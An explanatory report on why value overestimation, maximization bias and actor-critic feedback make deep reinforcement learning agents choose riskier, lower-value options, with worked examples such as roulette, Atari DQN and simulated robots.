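# How value overestimation and optimism make deep reinforcement learning agents take unintended risks

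## What it means for an agent to take more risk than its objective asks

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, to make a series of decisions by trial and error. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions, estimates how good they are, or both. Designers usually train the agent to collect as much reward as possible on average, an objective that ignores how widely outcomes vary around that average. Unintended risk-seeking occurs when the agent chooses riskier options than the stated objective prescribes and does worse on that objective as a result.

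Several learning processes can produce such behavior. An algorithm that takes the largest of several noisy estimates as the value of the best option tends to overestimate that value, an error known as maximization bias. An exploration bonus can reward gambling. An agent that imitates its best past results can mistake luck for skill, and an agent in a simulator can learn to exploit the simulator's randomness. Under other conditions, learning from noisy results makes agents too cautious.

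### Agents, returns and action values

The basic vocabulary is standard, and Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out at length. At each step the agent is in a state, which describes its current situation. It picks an action according to its policy, the rule that assigns actions to states. The action leads to a new state and yields a reward, which is a number. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from a given moment on:

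G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.86 at the start of a 15-step route and about 0.84 at the start of a 17-step route if it comes at the end, so the agent does better by taking the shorter route.

The action value, or Q-value, is the expected return from taking an action in a state and then following a given policy. An agent with a Q-value for every action can act greedily by taking the action with the highest value in the current state.

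Murphy illustrates this with a vertical corridor of three cells with an exit at each end. The agent can move up or down. Leaving by the bottom exit earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. With γ = 0.9, moving down is worth 1 in the lowest cell, 0.9 in the middle cell and 0.81 in the top cell. The greedy policy moves down in every cell.

The agent does not know these numbers at the start. Q-learning, one of the most common algorithms, finds them by correcting a guess after every step:

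Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state, a is the action taken in it, r is the reward, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The target is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), and the learning rate η sets how far the old estimate moves toward it. In the corridor, with all estimates starting at 0 and η = 1, the first successful exit raises the value of moving down in the lowest cell to 1. On the next run the middle cell's value rises to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and on the run after that the top cell's value rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

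Each target contains another estimate, so value spreads backward from the reward one cell at a time. This is called bootstrapping, and it can spread errors in the same way. Q-learning with a table of values provably converges to the correct values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. This guarantee does not carry over to deep reinforcement learning, where training is finite and a neural network replaces the table.

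### Why the standard objective ignores spread

Suppose an agent can choose between a sure payment of 0 and a bet whose payoff has mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1. If the payoff is normally distributed, the bet beats the sure payment about 46% of the time. An agent whose objective is to maximize expected return should still decline it every time, because it loses 0.1 on average. An agent that takes the bet is showing the unintended risk-taking that this report explains.

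The reason is that an action value is, by definition, an expected return. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the field's central task as finding the policy that maximizes expected discounted return. This objective is risk-neutral because it ranks policies only by their expected return, regardless of how widely outcomes vary. The Q-learning update is also risk-neutral. Each result of the bet moves the estimate a little up or down, and with a small learning rate the estimate settles near −0.1. It doesn't record how far the individual results were from that average.

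*Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) uses definitions of risk from economics. A risk-neutral rule selects the option with the highest expected reward. A risk-averse policy accepts a lower expected reward for more certainty, while a risk-seeking policy prefers a less certain option for the chance of a high reward. A risk-neutral objective therefore cannot distinguish between two options with the same mean. *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives an example of two actions that both have an expected return of 8 but differ in their distributions. Any random mixture of the two also has an expected return of 8, so every way of choosing between them is equally good under this objective.

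### A behavioral test

We can first test an agent's attitude to risk without looking inside it, by offering it options with the same mean but different spreads. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, call an algorithm risk-neutral if, in the long run, it picks actions with equal expectation equally often. This is stricter than the objective, since an agent that always picks the option with the wider spread loses nothing on average, so that preference is a warning sign but not yet a fault.

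The second step measures how strongly the agent leans toward the wider option. The experimenter gradually lowers that option's mean until the agent switches to the narrow one. The gap between the two means at the switch is the expected return the agent gives up for spread. An agent that takes the bet above instead of the sure payment gives up 0.1 per choice.

Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) ran a test of this kind at DeepMind in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents played twenty rounds with two slot-machine arms, one paying a fixed amount and the other a random amount with a variance of 0.5. The researchers varied the fixed payment and the mean of the risky arm, and recorded which arm each agent chose in the last round. A perfectly risk-neutral agent is indifferent between the arms exactly when their average payments are equal. The team had trained five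 agents with different settings of a risk parameter, β. As β rose, the line of indifference mostly shifted from combinations where the risky arm paid more on average to combinations where it paid less.

The agent with β = 0, which should have been risk-neutral, was slightly risk-averse. Delétang and colleagues suspect that the noisy exploration policy used in training caused this. If they are right, training shifted the agent's attitude to risk, in this case toward caution, although its objective didn't specify this.

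In longer tasks, the risky option is usually a route or a habit. The same team built a small grid world in which an agent had to reach a reward without stepping into water, while wind pushed it in a random direction half the time. Risk-averse agents took the longest way round, and risk-seeking agents walked right beside the water. The risk-neutral agent took a middle path and had the highest average return, but it still spent some time in the water. Risk-neutral agents accept danger when the average gain makes up for it, so the number of accidents alone is not enough to show that an agent takes too much risk.

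A low score alone also cannot show that a policy is risk-seeking. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) reports an agent that averaged 2.6 at a nearly risk-neutral setting, where the best attainable average was about 2.99, and attributes the difference to approximation errors. Calling a policy risk-seeking requires evidence of both a wider spread of returns and a lower average return.

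Some objectives are risk-averse. The survey chapter *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) recommends penalizing variability when a policy will run only a few times, because good and bad luck then have little chance to even out. A common choice is conditional value at risk, which *R2L* (2025) defines as the expected return given that the return falls at or below a chosen quantile, for example in the worst tenth of cases. Even a risk-neutral agent takes too much risk under such an objective.

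An agent can accidentally take more risk than its objective asks when its algorithm averages returns before applying a utility function, a formula that converts returns into the benefit the user gets from them. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024) analyze agents that do this in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the utility is the square root of the return, so that each extra point helps less than the one before. The agent can choose a gamble that returns 0 or 16 with equal chance, or a sure return of 6. The gamble's average utility is (0 + 4)/2 = 2, and the sure 6 has a utility of about 2.45, so the user is better off with the sure 6. An agent that stores only the gamble's average return, 8, computes a utility of about 2.83 for it and chooses the gamble.

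### Mistaken belief and real preference

If an agent overestimates all values by the same amount, its preferences among actions stay the same, as van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) observe in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*. Overestimation can distort the agent's choices when the error differs between actions, and the important case for risk is an error that grows with noise. A third possibility is that the designer built a preference for widely spread outcomes into the objective. The table applies these three cases to the choice between the sure 0 and the bet.

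| Agent | Value given to the sure payment | Value given to the bet | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates, risk-neutral | 0 | −0.10 | declines |
| Every estimate too high by 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | declines |
| Estimates too high by 0.15 × standard deviation | 0 | 0.05 | bets |
| Accurate estimates, objective adds 0.15 × variance | 0 | 0.05 | bets |

The third and fourth agents behave identically here. The third agent's value estimates are wrong, and its objective is neutral about risk. The fourth agent's estimates are accurate, but its objective favors a wider spread of outcomes, so its gambling is intended. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* includes an example of deliberate risk-taking, with an objective that concentrates on the best outcomes. At the most risk-seeking settings, the agent reached the highest possible return, about 4.5, roughly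 one time in eight.

The fourth row uses the formula that Delétang and colleagues work with. For payoffs that follow a bell curve, their agent values an uncertain payoff at

mean + (β/2) × variance

so the row corresponds to β = 0.3. The formula also shows how closely belief and preference can resemble each other. Delétang and colleagues interpret a non-zero β as distrust of the probability model: the agent acts as if the true distribution had a different mean, less a penalty for departing from the model. One can describe the same choices as a taste for variance or as a suspicion that the odds are better than they look.

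Observing an agent's choices will therefore often fail to show whether a mistaken estimate or a preference for risk is at work. Changing the estimate can separate them. If the agent's estimate of the bet's mean is replaced with the true figure, −0.1, and the rest of its decision rule is left alone, the third agent declines and the fourth still bets. More data can also help, though less reliably. It doesn't remove the preference, because the learning rule of Delétang and colleagues still settles at the formula's value, but it reduces the error in many mistaken estimates. Some errors persist, however. Van Hasselt and colleagues cite 1993 work by Thrun and Schwartz in which overestimates led to inferior policies even in the limit of endless training.

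A designer can change an agent's risk preference by changing its objective, but correcting a false belief requires better estimates. Haupt and Narayanan corrected the estimates of a learner that had become cautious, which restored its risk neutrality without changing its objective.

Adding a preference against risk corrects a false belief that favors risk only when the two effects happen to be the same size. If the third agent, whose error is 0.15 times the standard deviation, also has a penalty of 0.15 times the variance, the two cancel at a standard deviation of 1. At 0.5 the agent still overvalues the bet by about 0.04, and at 2 it undervalues the bet by 0.3 and turns down bets it should take. *On the Theory of Risk-Aware Agents* (2023) raises the same concern about practice. Because people judge risk-aware agents by expected return, training them on a distorted objective might not be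 optimal.

### Randomness and ignorance

*R2L* traces risk to two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment, which more data cannot remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data and shrinks as the agent learns more.

Murphy's example of a slot machine that pays either 1 or 0 involves both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the machine pays half the time. Uncertainty about the next payout is aleatoric, and its standard deviation stays at 0.5 even after a million pulls. Uncertainty about the payout rate is epistemic. If the agent starts out treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the standard deviation of its belief about the rate is about 0.29. After 100 pulls with 50 payouts, it is about 0.05.

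The distinction matters because an exploring agent may have good reason to seek out epistemic uncertainty, since it learns by trying unfamiliar options. Van Hasselt and colleagues warn against confusing this deliberate optimism with overestimation. Deliberate optimism favors options whose values the agent treats as uncertain, whereas the overestimates they study appear after the agent has updated its values, when those values seem certain.

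The two kinds of uncertainty are connected, however, because random payoffs slow down learning. An agent learns the value of a sure payment in one try. But after 100 tries of the bet with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1, its average result still has a standard deviation of 0.1, as large as the loss it needs to detect. If the payoffs are normally distributed, about 16% of agents would have an average above zero at that point, and a greedy agent among them would take the bet. After 2,500 tries, the chance of an average above zero is below one in a million.

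Errors of this kind are largest for the noisiest options, but they can make an agent take too little risk as well as too much. If the bet's true mean were +0.1, the same share of agents, 16%, would wrongly turn it down. Noise by itself makes an agent's choices worse without biasing them toward risk. That bias requires a learning process that favors estimates that happen to be too high.

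## How picking the highest estimate makes noisy options look valuable

Q-learning tends to overestimate the value of the next state because its target uses the highest estimated action value there, and that estimate is often highest partly by chance. This maximization bias grows with the noise in the estimates, so a state whose actions have unpredictable rewards can look better than a safe alternative that is worth more.

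### Why the highest estimate is too high

Suppose two bets are each worth exactly 0, and the agent's estimate of each is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal chance. In three of the four equally likely combinations, at least one estimate is +1, so the higher estimate is +1. In the fourth, both estimates are −1. The higher estimate therefore averages (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5, although each estimate on its own averages 0.

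The same thing happens with any number of noisy estimates Q̂₁, …, Q̂ₙ:

E[max Q̂ᵢ] ≥ max E[Q̂ᵢ]

The left side is the average of the highest estimate, and the right side is the highest of the averages. In every sample, the highest estimate is at least as large as each option's estimate, so its average is at least as large as each option's average, including the highest of those averages.

Rawat derives the result from Jensen's inequality, a theorem about convex functions. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The average output of such a function is at least its output at the average input. The maximum is a convex function of the estimates, so the average of the highest estimate is at least the highest of the average estimates.

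If each action's estimate is right on average, the highest estimate equals the best action's true value on average only if it always belongs to that action. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) points out that the agent would then have nothing left to learn about which action to choose. So the bias is present whenever the agent could still be wrong about the best action.

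### How large the error gets

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the bias for a simple case. A state has n actions with the same true value, and each estimate has an independent error that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −ε and ε. On average, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by

c = ε (n − 1)/(n + 1)

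We can derive this by rescaling the errors to run from 0 to 1. The largest of n such numbers is below y only if all n of them are, which has probability yⁿ, so the largest averages n/(n + 1). Converting back to the original scale gives 2ε × n/(n + 1) − ε, which simplifies to ε(n − 1)/(n + 1). The bias is a third of ε with two actions and two thirds of ε with five, and it approaches ε as the number of actions grows. One Q-learning update passes on γ times this bias, because the target discounts the next state's value.

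Errors from averaging many random results usually follow a normal distribution more closely than a uniform one. For n normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the bias is σ times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. Rawat gives the bias as 0.56σ for two actions, 1.42σ for eight and 2.07σ for 32. *QSIM* (2026) proves that the bias cannot exceed σ√(2 ln n), which is 2.04σ for eight actions. That paper studies teams of agents, where every combination of individual actions counts as a separate option. Five agents with eight actions each have 32,768 combinations, so the bound rises to 4.56σ.

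These figures assume that all the actions are equally good, which is the worst case. Waltz and Okhrin note in *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) that the bias is particularly large when the true values are nearly equal. In Rawat's simulations with eight actions and σ = 1, the bias fell from 1.42 to 0.67 when one action was better than the rest by 1. With σ = 0.25, it fell from 0.36 to 0.002, because noise that small almost never gives a worse action the highest estimate. Thrun and Schwartz expected large errors in navigation, where many movements lead to similarly good places, and small ones in board games, where few moves are good.

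### A losing state that looks profitable

This bias changes what the agent does in a well-known example from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. The agent starts in a state with two actions. One ends the task with a reward of 0. The other also earns 0 but leads to a second state, where every action ends the task with a random reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1. Suppose the second state has eight actions. The expected reward is −0.1 whichever one the agent picks, so a risk-neutral agent should end the task from the first state.

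If the agent has tried each bet k times and averaged the results, each estimate has a standard deviation of 1/√k. The second state then looks worth, on average,

−0.1 + 1.42/√k

After one try of each bet, this is 1.32. After 10 tries of each it is 0.35, and after 100 it is still 0.04. It reaches zero at about 200 tries per bet, or 1,600 in total. By then, an agent that divides its tries evenly and enters the state each time has lost about 160 in expected reward.

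The mistake is much more common with eight bets than with one. With the single bet of the previous section, about 16% of agents still had a positive average after 100 tries. With eight bets and 100 tries of each, about 75% of agents have at least one positive average, which is enough to make the second state look better than stopping.

Sutton and Barto simulated this task with an agent that chose at random 10% of the time. Random choice alone would send it into the losing state on 5% of runs. Early in training, the Q-learning agent entered the losing state far more often than it chose to stop, and its rate of entering stayed above 5% throughout.

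The bias is proportional to the bets' standard deviation, so if two states' bets have the same mean of −0.1, the state with the noisier, riskier bets looks better. The table gives the average results for eight bets.

| Standard deviation of each bet | Apparent value of the state after 25 tries per bet | Tries per bet until the state looks no better than stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.03 | 13 |
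| 0.5 | 0.04 | 51 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 203 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 810 |

Every state in the table has a true value of −0.1. After 25 tries per bet, an agent with these average estimates would turn down a guaranteed reward of up to 0.18 to enter the state with standard deviation 1, and up to 0.47 to enter the state with standard deviation 2. This unintended risk-seeking would reduce its expected return by as much as 0.28 in the first case and 0.57 in the second. The third agent in the previous section's table overestimated values by 0.15 times the standard deviation, which is the error that eight bets produce after about 90 tries each.

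*ADDQ* (Döring, Wille et al., 2025) analyzes a version with a set of random bets on each side of the starting state. The bets have a positive mean on the left and a negative mean on the right, so the agent should go left. But if the right side is much noisier or offers many more bets, Q-learning's estimates can favor it. Suppose each side has eight bets, with mean +0.1 and standard deviation 0.2 on the left, and mean −0.1 and standard deviation 2 on the right. After 25 tries per bet, the left looks worth about 0.16 and the right about 0.47. The right looks better until the agent has tried each bet about 164 times.

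Döring and colleagues also prove that if the agent tries the k bets on one side about N times each, Q-learning overestimates that side by at least a constant times σ√(ln k)/√N. The bias therefore depends on how much the payoffs vary (σ), how many bets there are and how often the agent has tried them. It can make an agent favor a state with 32 poor bets over a state with eight equally poor ones, even if all the payoffs vary by the same amount. Extra data can also outweigh extra randomness. Eight bets with standard deviation 2 and 400 tries each produce half as much bias as eight bets with standard deviation 1 and 25 tries each. Maximization bias reliably favors the more random option only if the agent has tried both options about equally often and both offer a similar number of choices.

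An agent that overestimates a bet chooses it more often, and the data it collects corrects some of the error. *Double Q-learning* (Van Hasselt, 2010) says that this can reduce Q-learning's overestimation. But the same habit can slow learning elsewhere. *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (2021) reports that greedy choices tend toward the actions with the largest bias, which makes exploration worse when some states have many more actions than others. The agent also has to take overrated bets repeatedly to correct its estimates, and it incurs losses as it does so.

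### When a single bet is overvalued

The upward bias arises only when an agent picks the highest of several estimates and uses it as a value. If the agent just averages the noisy results of one bet, its estimate can be too high or too low, as in the previous section, but it is right on average.

*Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) tests this by adding zero-mean noise to the action values inside the training target. Q-learning, which takes the maximum of those values, settled on estimates above the correct ones. The researchers also tested SARSA, whose target follows the agent's current policy. They averaged the noisy values over that policy's actions, and the noise had little effect. Taking the maximum did have a benefit, since Q-learning learned faster.

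Comparing a bet with one alternative is enough to create an overestimate. Among agents that have each tried a single bet 100 times, the 16% with positive averages prefer it to a sure 0. Their estimates average about +0.05, which is 0.15 above the bet's true value of −0.1. The estimates of all the agents still average −0.1, but those with low estimates turn the bet down, so the agents that take it overestimate its value on average.

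Bootstrapping then passes the error to earlier states. A state where the agent chooses between the sure 0 and this bet is worth 0, since the best decision is to decline. But the maximum of 0 and the noisy estimate averages about 0.008, so the agent would accept a small loss of reward to reach that state.

Decision analysts call the same effect the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer’s Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) examines what happens when people estimate the value of several alternatives and choose the one with the highest estimate. In one example, three alternatives are all worth 0, and their estimates have normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1. The chosen alternative's estimate averages 0.85, so the decision maker should expect to get 0.85 less than estimated, even though each estimate is unbiased on its own. This expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move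 apart. *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some of the original simulation results because of an error in the model, but this pattern remained.

Their remedy is to adjust the estimates with Bayesian methods before comparing them. Such methods combine each estimate with a prior, which describes what values are plausible before seeing that estimate. In the simplest version, the prior is a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², and the estimate x has an error variance of s². The adjusted value is

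m + [τ²/(τ² + s²)] × (x − m)

This adjustment pulls every estimate toward the prior mean m, and it pulls noisy estimates more strongly. If the prior is correct, the adjusted value is the alternative's expected value given the evidence, so choosing the alternative with the highest adjusted value does not lead to disappointment on average.

The adjustment can reverse the preference for noisy bets. In the table above, the highest estimates after 25 tries per bet average 0.18 for the state with standard deviation 1 and 0.47 for the state with standard deviation 2. If the prior has mean −0.1 and standard deviation 0.1, the adjusted values are about −0.04 and −0.07, so the agent now declines both states and ranks the noisier one lower.

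The result depends on the prior, however. With a prior mean of 0, the less noisy state's adjusted value is about +0.04, and the agent still enters it. A hierarchical model avoids guessing the prior by estimating it from the whole group of alternatives. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler use this kind of analysis. In the table's example, the average over all eight bets would help estimate the prior mean, because it does not favor the lucky ones.

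Ordinary Q-learning cannot make this adjustment because it doesn't track how uncertain its estimates are. Van Hasselt considers subtracting the expected bias, but the size of that bias depends on the number of actions and on the unknown distributions of rewards and transitions.

### Roulette

Van Hasselt showed how large the error can become in a simulation of roulette. The player has 170 ways to bet, such as on a single number or on a color, and stakes $1 each time. All but one of these bets lose about 5.3 cents on average. The exception, a bet on five numbers called the top line, loses 7.9 cents. After any bet, the player returns to the same state and can bet again, with no limit on funds. The player can also walk away, which ends the game and is worth $0.

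The discount factor was 0.95. In each trial, the algorithm updated its estimates for all 171 actions at once, so each received the same amount of data. Van Hasselt tried two learning rate schedules. In the linear schedule, the learning rate for the nth update was 1/n, and in the polynomial schedule it was 1/n^0.8, which shrinks more slowly.

After 100,000 trials, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67 with the linear schedule, and between $9.58 and $9.64 with the polynomial one. A typical bet is actually worth −$0.053 if the player places it once and then walks away. A player who follows Q-learning's estimates never walks away, and the discounted loss from betting forever is 0.053/(1 − 0.95), or about $1.05.

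Double Q-learning, which chooses the best action with one set of estimates and scores it with another, approached the correct values much faster and did not significantly underestimate them in this task. Both algorithms were tested on the same game with the same kinds of learning rate, so the comparison is strong evidence that Q-learning's use of the maximum caused the error.

The experiment measured estimates without letting an agent choose its bets, so it shows which policy follows from the estimates, not how an agent would behave while learning. The estimates also make gambling look better than walking away, but they barely separate the riskiest bets from the safer ones. A $1 bet on a single number has a standard deviation of about $5.76, against about $1 for a bet on red, yet Q-learning's values for all the bets lie within a few cents of one another. Nearly all of the error comes from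 the estimated value of returning to the table, which every bet shares. Walking away has no such error because it leads to no further decision.

Bootstrapping explains how an error of this kind can grow. If every target is too high by a constant amount d, the estimate absorbs d from its own target, γd from the next state's target, γ²d from the one after that, and so on:

d + γd + γ²d + … = d/(1 − γ)

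With a discount factor of 0.95, this multiplies the error by up to 20 if the agent can keep making decisions indefinitely, or by up to about 8 if the task ends after ten steps. *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* adds that if the starting estimates are right on average, the later ones are either right or too high on average, so the error cannot be expected to average out over time.

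Thrun and Schwartz show that this accumulation can lead to bad choices even when rewards aren't random. In their example, the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, so states farther from the goal should be worth less. If every maximum along the path is too high by c, those states look more valuable once the discount factor exceeds 1/(1 + c), and the agent has a reason to postpone reaching the goal. With five actions and errors of up to 0.1, c is about 0.067 and the threshold is about 0.94.

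In roulette, a constant error that accumulates explains only part of the $22. By trial 100,000, the average result of a single-number bet has a standard deviation of about 2 cents, and the luckiest of the 38 such bets would exceed its true average by about 4 cents. Multiplying that by 20 still gives less than $1. Most of the error must come from the early trials, when the estimates were much noisier.

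The linear schedule starts with a learning rate of 1, so a single-number bet that wins on the first trial gets an estimate of $35. On the second trial, the target for every bet includes 0.95 × $35 = $33.25 for the chance to play again. The algorithm corrects this mistake very slowly because each new target includes 95% of the existing error and the learning rate keeps shrinking. Without further noise, the error would fall in proportion to 1/n^0.05, so about 56% of it would remain after 100,000 trials. Halving the remaining error would take about a million times as many trials.

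The polynomial schedule forgets early results sooner, which helps explain its lower figures. Rawat shows the schedule's effect in a small machine-replacement problem, where the algorithm only evaluates a fixed policy and never takes a maximum. After 20,000 steps, the error was 1.71 with a learning rate of 1/n and 0.045 with 1/n^0.7. Learning rates that shrink quickly can therefore preserve an early mistake, and in roulette, taking the maximum ensures that the mistake favors betting.

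Despite this overestimation, Q-learning with a table of values has been proven to converge to the correct values. As data accumulate, the noise in each estimate shrinks toward zero, and the highest estimate approaches the true value of the best action. In roulette, the estimate for every bet would eventually fall below zero, leaving walking away as the best option. But the proof gives no useful limit on how long this takes, and Döring and colleagues note that convergence often becomes visible only after millions of updates.

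## How deep networks spread the overestimates and act on them

In roulette, the overestimates came from random payoffs. Deep reinforcement learning agents overestimate values even when nothing in the environment is random, because a neural network's estimates are never exact and taking the highest one favors estimates that are too high, whatever caused the error. The network spreads these errors to other states, and the agent learns to choose the overestimated actions. Whether it takes unintended risks as a result depends on which states and actions it overestimates and whether new data corrects the errors.

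### Why a deterministic environment still produces the bias

Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that the bias doesn't depend on the source of the error. Suppose a state has m actions with the same true value V. The errors in their estimates add up to zero, but the estimates are not all correct, and the average squared error is C. Then

max Q̂ ≥ V + √(C/(m − 1))

For example, suppose four actions are each worth 10, and the errors in their estimated values add up to zero and have an average square of 3. The highest estimate must then be at least 10 + √(3/3) = 11. If every error were below 1, at most three could be positive, so the positive errors would total less than 3, and so would their squares. The negative errors would also total less than 3 in size, so their squares would total less than 9. All four squares would then total less than 12, but an average of 3 requires a total of 12. The estimates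 11, 11, 11 and 7 reach the minimum.

The formulas in the previous section give the average bias for independent random errors. This theorem covers any errors that cancel out across the actions, even if they depend on one another or aren't random. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that the typical overestimate grows with the number of actions, even though the theorem's minimum shrinks. The overestimate is that small only when one estimate is far too low and all the others are slightly too high.

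They illustrated the theorem by fitting curves to error-free data. Each state was a point on a line and had ten actions, all with the same true value, which followed a smooth curve along the line. For each action, they fitted a polynomial to the true values at whole-number points between −6 and 6, leaving out a different pair of neighboring points each time, so the ten polynomials differed. The highest of the ten was above the true value almost everywhere.

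A more flexible polynomial matched the sampled points but was less accurate between them, which made the overestimates larger. Using a bigger network therefore does not reliably fix overestimation when data are sparse.

Real training is harder than this because the agent has no true values to fit, only targets that contain its own estimates, which may already be too high. A network also computes all its estimates from shared weights, so updating one state's value changes those of similar states. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, note that each update reduces the error on a small batch of data, with no guarantee for states outside it. The remaining gaps between estimates and their targets accumulate over later steps, as the errors did in roulette. With a discount factor of 0.99, a gap of 0.1 at every step makes the value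 10 too high.

### Predicted and actual returns in Atari games

DQN (deep Q-network) is a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action from screen images. Van Hasselt and colleagues measured the error in these estimates by training DQN separately on 49 Atari games. During training, they regularly averaged the highest estimated action value over 125,000 steps of play. They then ran the best policy from each training run and calculated the discounted return it actually obtained. If the estimates were unbiased, the two figures should match at the end of training.

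DQN overestimated values in all 49 games, by varying amounts, even though the games are deterministic. In two games, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates rose so high that the researchers plotted them on a logarithmic scale. The agent's scores in both games fell as the overestimation began.

The comparison probably understates the error in these two games. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) defines overestimation relative to the true value of the policy that picks the highest-valued action. By the end of training, that policy scored worse than the earlier policy used as the benchmark.

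Learning was much more stable when the researchers changed only the target, using one network to choose the next action and another to score it. This is good evidence that overestimation caused much of the fall in scores, although Q-learning with a neural network can also be unstable for other reasons.

In Pong, however, DQN slightly overestimated its returns and still played optimally. The experiment also provides little evidence about risk. In a deterministic game, an action's outcome doesn't vary, so an overrated action is usually a bad move rather than a gamble.

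### The loop between actor and critic

Q-learning compares every action in a state, which is impractical when actions are continuous, such as the forces applied to a robot's joints. Many algorithms for such tasks use two networks, an actor that outputs an action and a critic that estimates its value. Training adjusts the actor so that the critic gives its actions higher values, which moves the actor toward a maximum of the critic's estimates without the algorithm calculating one explicitly.

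Suppose the true value of action a is 10 − a², so the best action is 0. The critic's error is either +0.4a or −0.4a with equal chance, so it averages zero for every action. If the error is +0.4a, the critic's estimate is highest at a = 0.2, where it is 10.04 and the true value is 9.96. If the error is −0.4a, the estimate is highest at a = −0.2, where both values are the same as before. In both cases, once the actor has learned to choose the action with the highest estimate, that estimate is 0.08 too high.

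The critic then uses the actor's choice to update its value estimate for the previous state. The target is r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the actor would take in the next state, so it includes the overestimate. This makes the previous state look better than it is, and the actor shifts toward actions that lead there. If errors of this size recur at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, the estimate ends up about 8 too high and the actual return about 4 below the best possible.

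Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this bias arises under fairly general conditions. They compare the actor after a small update that follows the critic with a hypothetical actor after an update that follows the true values. The critic rates the first actor at least as highly as the second, while the first actor's true value is at most as high as the second's. If the critic doesn't underestimate the hypothetical actor on average, it follows that

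critic's value of actual actor ≥ critic's value of hypothetical actor ≥ true value of hypothetical actor ≥ true value of actual actor

So the critic's value estimate for the actual actor is at least the true value, and usually higher. The proof does not apply if the critic's estimates are already too low, and some remedies in later sections use this exception.

"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" tested whether value overestimation happens in practice by training DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a widely used actor-critic algorithm, to make two simulated robots walk or hop. The study compared the critic's average value estimate over 10,000 states with the average discounted return from 1,000 runs of the current policy. The estimates were clearly too high on both tasks.

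In another experiment, on the hopping robot, the critic's values diverged only when the actor and critic learned from each other. DDPG calculates its targets with a slowly changing copy of the critic, called a target network, and the researchers varied how fast this copy updated. When they kept the actor fixed, the critic's values settled at similar levels at every speed. When the actor kept learning from the critic, fast updates made the values diverge wildly.

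Duan, Guan and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic*, measured the error on four simulated walking and running tasks. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that also rewards the actor for varying its actions. The table compares a single-critic version with the standard version, which uses the lower of two critics' estimates in its targets. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

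| Task | Overestimate with one critic | Return with one critic | Return with two critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1.6% | 16,445 | 17,300 |
| Ant | 9.2% | 6,783 | 7,856 |
| Humanoid | 15.9% | 8,525 | 9,019 |
| Walker2d | 943.8% | 2,176 | 5,878 |

On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the single critic's estimates averaged more than ten times the true value, and the return was 63% lower than with two critics. The overestimate varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 684 percentage points. The poor policy also accounts for part of the relative overestimate, because the same error is a larger percentage of a lower true return.

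The damage depends on the task. When Fujimoto and colleagues removed the second critic's correction from their algorithm, the average return on Ant, a four-legged robot, fell from 4,185 to 850, but on HalfCheetah it rose slightly, from 9,533 to 9,793.

These results show that overestimation can lead to much worse policies, but not that those policies were riskier. Testing that would require measuring how much one policy's returns vary over many attempts. The spreads that Duan and colleagues report are between training runs, so they reflect how reliably the algorithm learns, not how much risk its agents take.

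### When the error turns into gambling

Suppose a robot can take a wide path worth 10 on average or a narrow ledge worth 9 on average, and the ledge's outcome is less predictable. If the critic overestimates the ledge by 1.5 and the path by 0.2, it values the ledge at 10.5 and the path at 10.2, so the robot takes the ledge and gets 1 less on average. If the errors are swapped, the robot prefers the path more strongly than it should. Overestimation makes an agent choose a riskier option with a lower true value only when the critic overestimates that option more than the safer one, by more than the difference in their true values.

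Random outcomes can produce this pattern. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that the variance of a value estimate grows with the variance of future rewards, so unpredictable options tend to have larger errors for the actor to exploit. Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, derives an upper limit on the overestimate that one update can add:

overestimate ≤ (γ/2α̃) × E[max σ²(s′, a′)]

Here σ² measures the uncertainty in the value of each action in the next state, and the formula uses the largest of these uncertainties. The parameter α̃ is smaller when the actor exploits the critic's estimates more fully, for instance because it learns faster. Doubling σ quadruples the upper limit on the error, though the actual error may be much smaller.

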